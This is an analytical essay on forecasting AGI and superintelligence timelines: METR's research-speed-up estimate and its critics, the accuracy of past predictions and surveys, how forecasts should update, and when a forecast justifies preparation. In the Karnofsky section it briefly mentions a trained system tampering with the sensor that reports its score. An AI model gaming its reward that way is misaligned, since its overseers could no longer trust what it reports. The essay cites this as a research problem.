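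Anthropic's staff had informally reported that AI made them about 12 times faster, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. Cotra compared a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company. She argued that if the speed-up keeps growing as AI improves, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### How other forecasters reacted

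Several people who follow the subject closely moved their dates earlier or warned that very little time was left. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies didn't slow down. This is much less confident than "SAR will probably arrive in 2027", though superintelligence is also a more demanding event.

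For a year and a half, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI systems couldn't learn well enough on the job to replace office workers. He still thinks this limits existing systems, but *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) defends his new forecast of superintelligence by 2030. These views are compatible because AI that is a poor substitute for an employee could still help build better AI.

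Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and that the companies had been saying for months that their research was accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz thought that many of the people now revising their dates should have done so earlier. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

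### The sceptics' case

METR's report is difficult to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove private information, took out most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR took no payment and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

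Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR saw the hidden evidence and still reached its conclusion. But METR also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to read it, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

Staff members' estimates of their own speed are weaker evidence. The figure of 12 came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, answered with emoji. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. It had criticized a more formal survey in May, when its review of an earlier Anthropic report objected to the survey's sample size and framing and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up (METR, 2026).

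Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind after working out what such speed-ups would imply (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). He calculated that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade. His figures fit the same square-root rule as Cotra's, under which making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many people.

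OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The typical researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster. The comparison probably understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI's researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large to ignore, and people seem less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how productive they feel.

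Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the separate supply of compute that researchers use for experiments. If that supply grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress in a model by Greenblatt would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. This is close to the bottom of the range METR would find unsurprising. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

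If he is right, the acceleration is real but less likely to keep reinforcing itself. Better AI can speed up researchers again next month, whereas more experiments need more chips, which someone has to build and pay for. Anthropic knows how much computing power it gave to experiments each month. Publishing those figures would help settle this part of the argument without revealing what the experiments were.

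Tadepalli also has some doubts because of other companies' progress. Google DeepMind's latest models had caught up on many benchmarks, although its published results on automating research were closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company with the most of it should have been extending its lead. But Google may have made up for having less help with computing power or good ideas, and Tadepalli accepts that Google's unreleased models are probably still behind.

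His remaining objection applies even if SAR arrives in 2027. AI research happens mostly on computers, where an AI can try something and quickly find out whether it worked. Becoming better than top experts at law, management or medicine may require data that developers can collect only slowly, by watching how decisions turn out. The AI Futures Model converts research ability into general ability but describes this step as very rough, and METR's report contains no evidence about it.

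Ege Erdil has moved his median for full automation from 2045 to 2040. In a late November debate with Kokotajlo, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either probability was high enough to justify a plan.

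## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 is more likely than not, while Erdil gives it about a 20% chance. It will be clear by then whether one has happened, but the result won't settle whose probability was better, because events with a 20% chance are common and Kokotajlo has never said that an explosion is certain.

The result will still slightly favour one of them. If we treat Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, an explosion is 2.5 times as likely on his view as on Erdil's (50 ÷ 20), and no explosion is 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on his (80 ÷ 50). Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should put 71% on Kokotajlo's view if an explosion happens, or 62% on Erdil's if it doesn't.

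Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many events with known outcomes. For example, we can test a weather forecaster by taking a hundred days on which she gave a 70% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, and asking thousands of researchers doesn't help because all their forecasts depend on that event. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

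People have tried to work around the problem by studying old predictions, scoring forecasts of nearer events, and checking whether forecasts change over time as they should.

### The record of old predictions

The best-known study of old predictions is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the middle of any range, and if someone had predicted slightly weaker or stronger AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

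The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. But many predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the predictor's work sound important, while no one can prove it wrong until late in the predictor's career. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, fit the predictions poorly. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

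Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and they were similar to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions probably had the same errors, and that experts predicted no better than anyone else.

Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Five people, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison between experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

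Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the predictor's background.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The pattern is strong among people who chose to work on AGI or write about the future, but fairly weak among ordinary AI researchers.

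A more serious problem with any collection of public predictions is that people who think human-level AI is at least a century away rarely announce it. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and his respondents outnumbered the people who made the well-known public predictions before 1980 by about ten to one. Most respondents seem to have expected human-level AI after 2014. They were right that it would not come sooner, but Armstrong and Sotala's data appear to count the whole survey as one prediction.

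The failed predictions are also a biased sample. By 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had already passed, so the sample includes only early dates, such as Herbert Simon's 1985. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not yet have failed, however bad the reasoning behind it. And a wait of 16 to 25 years from 2012 ends between 2028 and 2037, which no longer looks foolish.

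Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback still holds. They drew on research showing that experts become reliable at tasks they repeat when they quickly find out whether they were right. Predicting AGI meets neither condition, so they advised forecasters to predict steps along the way and check those predictions, as many people have since done.

### Scoring three forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

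A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, included three suitable questions about 2025. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in each of three areas, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

| Area in which OpenAI might raise its risk rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 1 | 0.16 |
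| Models acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | 1 | 0.49 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.26 |

The respondents' average squared error was 0.26, very slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every event a 50% chance. But even if their probabilities had been exactly right, their expected error would have been 0.23. A correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), because the error is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, all three events would happen about 12% of the time. Three questions are therefore too few to distinguish poor judgement from mild bad luck, and it would take dozens to do so with any confidence.

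### What people expected for 2025

The rest of the survey asked for numbers, which give more information per question. Epoch AI reviewed the answers from 421 people, mostly fairly junior, who found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts. These respondents were unusually enthusiastic or frightened about AI's prospects. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

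| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
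| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Some respondents had assumed companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because these scores would make their models look dangerous.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey quoted an out-of-date starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, so their forecasts would have been far too low even with the correct starting figure. The respondents expected more from AI than nearly anyone else did, yet they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated how worried the public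 would be about AI, perhaps because they assumed other people would soon share their concern.

### What LEAP expected for 2026

The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters has a broader range of views, and its forecasts for 2026 have been too low. Todd published the forecasts he made as a panellist alongside those of the other groups.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% in September |
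| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |

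Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was further off. He expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030. But the AI Digest's respondents, who answered at least six months before him, expected 40% by the end of 2025, which was higher than his forecast for a year later. People who followed AI closely and expected a lot from it made better use of the available information.

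He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 no one knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Early on, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so if a forecaster sees a two-point gain and expects another two points next time, their forecasts will soon be far too low.

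The expert panel's time-horizon forecasts seem to follow the slower trend. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, as the horizon did on average from 2019 to 2025, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is the experts' median forecast. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd had predicted. Eighteen days after the survey opened, and while it was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, which was already close to the panel's year-end forecast.

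### The miss in mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054, a few years later than the researchers' answer in 2023. According to VentureBeat, the 2023 respondents also thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish.

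Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in July 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down, with some tiny part of the fluid flowing infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

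The researchers' median forecast was that the proof would take about 29 years, and it came after 21 months. A median can be right even if the event comes early, but if the chance of a proof had been the same every year, a median of 29 years would imply only about a 4% chance of one within 21 months.

Other forecasters were closer, though most were still too late. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, with about a quarter of the probability before 2030. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) drew 230 forecasters, who at one point gave it a 38% chance. Todd had put the chance of such a proof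 by the end of 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as fantasy.

A strict judge might not accept that AI produced the September proof alone. The agents built on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. The Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the proof may never satisfy it. A few forecasts could therefore still be correct as worded, but almost nobody who forecast 2054 expected this much AI involvement in 2026.

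In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala suggested why mathematics might surprise people. They thought people were fairly good at predicting "grind", progress that takes only money and hard work, but bad at predicting insight, such as the solution to a famous unsolved problem. The researchers surveyed in 2024 may have assumed that mathematics would need human-like flashes of insight, but some of it could be done with a very large amount of computation.

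### How fast is the world moving compared with *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* made dozens of specific predictions about the period leading up to its intelligence explosion. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked the early ones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by calculating a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, while at a pace of 0.5, a change that takes one month in the scenario takes two in reality.

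AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence that fills the year 2027. A February 2026 estimate put the overall pace of actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By July, with more data, a preliminary estimate was about 75%, at which the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

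Individual results varied a lot around the average. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion around four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded most of the descriptive predictions as on pace, including one that AI assistants able to use a computer would appear in 2025 and struggle to attract users.

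Some of the grades are hard to interpret. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. AI's help to programmers was behind schedule mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its size in early 2025, so they had misjudged the starting level rather than the speed of change. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for the same 2025 data. The authors, who have published their spreadsheet, consider this a worse measure, but they were grading their own work, and an outsider might have chosen differently.

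A pace below 1 was to be expected, because the scenario followed the year its authors considered most likely, and their median estimates were later. More recently, the error has been in the opposite direction, since their model assigned a very low probability to the speed-up that METR estimated in November 2026.

### Who has come closest?

In October 2026, Todd compared how accurate different groups' forecasts had been over the previous 18 months. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Experts underestimated it, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. He also thinks *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, although it too underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized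 revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd's comparison is informal, and he isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the results of the 2022 tournament, the XPT, put superforecasters and experts in the same order as Todd does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the XPT questions whose answers are now known. On three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

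Superforecasters have overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture about thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Experts' forecasts were further off on both.

These results don't amount to many independent tests. If language models improve faster than people expect, they exceed the forecasts on mathematics, reading and programming all at once, and everyone who expected a lot from AI looks accurate. The same people would all have looked wrong if progress had been slow. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the recent trend, though many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities that suit such rules.

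Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, for example, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. This was a safe prediction, though inferring mass unemployment directly from benchmark scores would have been wrong. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than nearly everyone expected, but Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

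By Todd's rule, events take up to three times as long as company leaders predict, so if a leader says AGI is two years away, it might take anywhere from two to six years. But the rule is based on predictions about the next few months, and no one has been able to test it on longer-term ones.

### How should a forecast move?

Forecasts can also be checked before the event by looking at how they change. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and expects to say 50% next year. She already expects the evidence to support a higher figure, so she should raise her forecast today. A good forecaster's probability for a fixed event will go up and down with the news, but she shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move.

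Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty as p(1 − p), the same quantity as the expected Brier score. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For anyone who updates correctly on the evidence,

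expected total of (change in p)² = uncertainty at the start − expected uncertainty at the end

In other words, people who keep changing their minds should on average be getting closer to knowing the answer.

The simplest example, in a 2019 draft of the paper, is a person watching two coin tosses and forecasting two heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Half the time the first coin is tails and her forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50%, then moves to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty.

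The same calculation applies to AGI. At the end of 2026, the hypothetical forecaster from the beginning gave a 22% chance of the event by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2036. The calculation assumes that by the end of 2030 she learns only whether the event has happened.

| By the end of 2030 | Chance | New probability for 2036 | Squared movement | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has happened | 22% | 100% | 0.250 | 0 |
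| It hasn't happened | 78% | 36% | 0.020 | 0.230 |
| Average | | 50% | 0.071 | 0.179 |

The 36% is the remaining 28 points of probability before 2036 divided by the 78% chance that it hasn't happened yet. Her uncertainty falls from 0.250 to an average of 0.179, and this drop of 0.071 equals the average movement. Her average new probability is still 50%, so there is no predictable drift.

Her median date, however, moves later if 2030 ends without the event. Her new median is the date that splits the remaining 78% of her distribution in half, which is where her original curve reaches 61%. A straight line between the points in the table puts that date in early 2041, about four years later than her original median. By her median, AGI is still ten years away in 2030, as it was in 2026, even though she has done nothing wrong.

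A median should therefore slip later when nothing happens, by an amount that depends on the shape of the distribution. This is a partial defence of the people Armstrong and Sotala studied. A field that keeps predicting AI in about twenty years may be making excuses, but it may also be correctly reporting that it has learned little. The Metaculus median for the stronger AGI question was the same in December 2026 as 22 months before, so news about AI must have pulled it earlier to offset this slippage.

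### What do repeated moves earlier show?

Time alone pushes median forecasts later, so forecasters who move their medians earlier have either learned something they didn't expect or changed their method. Many groups have moved theirs earlier since 2020. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the signal.

A large rise in a probability isn't proof that forecasters react too slowly, so it doesn't by itself justify expecting the dates to keep getting earlier or subtracting a few years now. Augenblick and Rabin show that underreacting to evidence produces too little movement, but well-calibrated forecasts can also move a lot. A well-calibrated forecaster at 20% has up to a one in three chance of reaching 60% at some point, because rising that far more often would push the average forecast above 20%. A rise from 20% to 40%, roughly the change in superforecasters' answers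 for mid-century between 2022 and 2026, could happen to good forecasters up to half the time.

The many groups that revised their forecasts were also mostly reacting to the same few surprises, above all to what language models could do. Their revisions are therefore far from independent, and ten people being surprised by ChatGPT should count as much closer to one surprise than to ten.

The forecasts have not all moved in one direction, either. The Metaculus median and Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates all moved later during 2025. A reader who subtracted a few years in early 2025, expecting forecasts to keep getting earlier, would have seen these move the other way.

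The formal test has been more useful on ordinary questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, so these forecasters tended to overreact. People who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should have.

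There aren't enough data to test AGI forecasts this way. A forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of accumulating a movement (the sum of squared changes in her probability) of 2.69. A change of ten percentage points adds only 0.01, so she would need 269 of them to reach that limit. Augenblick and Rabin suspect that the true limit is nearer 1.31, but reaching it with a ten-point change every quarter would still take more than thirty years. The rule applies to probabilities, which must stay between 0% and 100%, and not to published median dates, which can move by any amount. Augenblick and Rabin prove that even wild swings in an expected date can be reasonable if the range of possible dates is wide enough.

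### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

The case for taking benchmark forecasts seriously is that many people expected AGI late because they expected AI to improve slowly. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 was wrong about how the technology develops, so it would be odd for them to keep an AGI date based on the same view. Forecasters also get regular feedback only from forecasts of nearer steps, and those who do well on them have at least shown they can follow the field.

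The evidence that skill at short-range forecasting transfers to long-range forecasting is weak, though. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the XPT, accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to people's views about the risk of human extinction. This result concerns risk rather than dates, but here too, short-range accuracy didn't help identify whose long-range forecasts to believe.

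Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions leak into models' training data. A forecaster can predict every score correctly without knowing how far the last benchmark is from AGI.

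How much the results of 2025 and 2026 should change a forecast depends on the reasons behind it. Someone who predicted a late date because they expected benchmark scores to rise slowly should have moved it much earlier. Erdil's reasons were mostly about computing power, data and how growth slows down, so a perfect score on FrontierMath is much weaker evidence against his forecast.

Mathematics is the best example of benchmark success carrying over to original research. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and finding something new, but AI did both within months of each other. Benchmark success has not yet carried over to employment in the same way. AI can do many desk-job tasks when a tester sets them one at a time, but employers have so far kept most of their staff.

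The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. They include the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy made up of software and information services. Accurate answers to these questions would be a better reason to trust a forecaster about AGI than accurate predictions on another benchmark, but they will come too late to help judge several of the forecasts that most need checking, which put AGI before 2030.

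## When does a forecast justify preparation?

A government that wants to be ready for AGI before 2030 has to act before it knows which forecasters were right. Its decision depends on their probabilities, but also on how much harm AI could cause, what preparation costs, how long it takes and what people could still do later. Two officials who both see a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to spend money on preparation now.

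### A 10% chance within twenty years

Karnofsky separated his forecast from the decision when he explained in 2016 why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. He forecast only that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He relied less on surveys than on detailed discussions with three junior researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

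Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that this was enough to act on, even though transformative AI might well be more than a century away. He thought the stakes more than made up for the low probability, because they were so much higher than in any area of US policy his organisation had explored. A 10% chance cuts a problem's expected importance to a tenth so, other things being equal, AI is the better priority if it would matter more than ten times as much as the alternative. If the true chance is 1%, it would have to matter more than a hundred times as much.

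Karnofsky's biggest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had once believed that AI would change too much for current research to be relevant by the time it mattered. This was less of a concern if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and researchers had also convinced him that some technical problems were worth studying whatever the date. One such problem is that a system trained to get a high score might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports it.

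He treated 20 years as urgent because new research fields grow slowly. If he had thought the chance within 20 years was negligible, he would still have worked on AI risk, but with lower priority.

The same forecast led him to support only some kinds of preparation. He wanted to fund research and train more people, but he thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, since it could delay useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that publicity about the risks could bring on such regulation and make AI researchers hostile to the subject.

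When the stakes are enormous, even a low probability can seem to justify almost anything. Oren Etzioni compared worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the comparison fails if the probability is more than tiny. Most people would not call 10% tiny. By 2025, Toner could argue that even the sceptics' dates were close enough to call for action.

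### The asteroid and the fire alarm

Some researchers thought AI was too far away to worry about. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replied in 2019 that the right time to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

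The asteroid comparison is a good answer to people who think a distant date is reason enough to wait, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to do. Astronomers who found an asteroid heading for Earth would know the date of the impact and that it would be a disaster, while people preparing for AI know neither the date nor how dangerous it will be. Engineers would also have a fairly clear idea of what it means to deflect an asteroid.

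Other people accept that the time to prepare will come, but expect a clear sign when it does. Yudkowsky argued that they will never get one in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, and 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

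Yudkowsky thinks people stay calm because they don't want to look foolish, and they watch others who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He expected the signs of AGI to be like smoke, always open to argument. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can miss how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

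Yudkowsky also described a conference panel that had mostly agreed AGI was very far off. He asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave hesitant answers, one of which was emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that the panellists hadn't based their distant dates for AGI on any worked-out view of how AI would progress.

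Etzioni is more optimistic about warning signs, which he calls canaries after the birds that warned miners of gas. His critic on the forum pointed out that these signs help only if they appear well before AGI. A sign that comes three years ahead leaves enough time for a safeguard that takes two years, but not for one that takes eight.

Yudkowsky's own example also points to a difficulty with acting on weak signs. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding a real fire. People put up with false alarms because leaving a building takes only a few minutes. Stopping the development of a technology means giving up far more, so it should require stronger evidence. One reader of the essay suggested that people obey fire alarms mainly because they have practised since childhood. On that view, governments could agree in advance which result would trigger which response,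 even if the result were ambiguous.

### A safeguard that takes eight years

Suppose a safeguard, such as a system of international inspections, takes 8 years to build. If a government starts now, the safeguard will be ready in year 8. If it starts in 5 years, the safeguard will be ready in year 13. Starting now makes a difference only if transformative AI arrives between those years, because the safeguard will be unfinished either way before year 8 and ready either way after year 13.

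If the wait for AI follows a log-normal curve with a median of m years and a sigma of 1, the chance of this is

P(8 < T ≤ 13) = Φ(ln(13 ÷ m)) − Φ(ln(8 ÷ m))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a median of 15 years, this is Φ(−0.14) − Φ(−0.63), or 44% − 26%, which is 18%.

| Median wait for AI | AI arrives before year 8 | AI arrives between years 8 and 13 | AI arrives after year 13 |
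|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 years | 41% | 19% | 40% |
| 15 years | 26% | 18% | 56% |
| 30 years | 9% | 11% | 80% |

A shorter timeline doesn't always strengthen the case for a given measure. The case for starting the safeguard now is strongest for someone with a median of about 10 years. It is about half as strong for someone with a median of 3 years, who thinks AI will probably arrive before anyone can finish it.

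A shorter timeline strengthens the case for quick measures. Suppose a safeguard takes one year to complete and work on it could start now or in five years. Starting now matters if transformative AI arrives between years 1 and 6. The chance of that is 62% if the forecast's median is 3 years away, 18% if it is 15 years away and 5% if it is 30 years away. Someone whose timeline has become much shorter should therefore often switch to a quicker project, not just work harder on the old one.

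The example assumes that a half-built safeguard is worthless, but most research and many institutions have some value before they are finished. It also assumes that the work would take as long if it began later. If better tools cut the work from 8 years to 5, a safeguard started late would be ready in year 10. For a forecast with a median of 15 years, the chance that starting now matters would then fall from 18% to 8%. AI may well speed up research this much, but is less likely to speed up negotiations between governments.

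### Weighing the costs

Starting now is worthwhile if

p × B > C

Let p be the chance that AI arrives in the period when the safeguard would be ready only if work starts now. B is the harm that the finished safeguard would prevent, and C is the extra cost of starting now instead of later. Starting now is justified if p is greater than C ÷ B.

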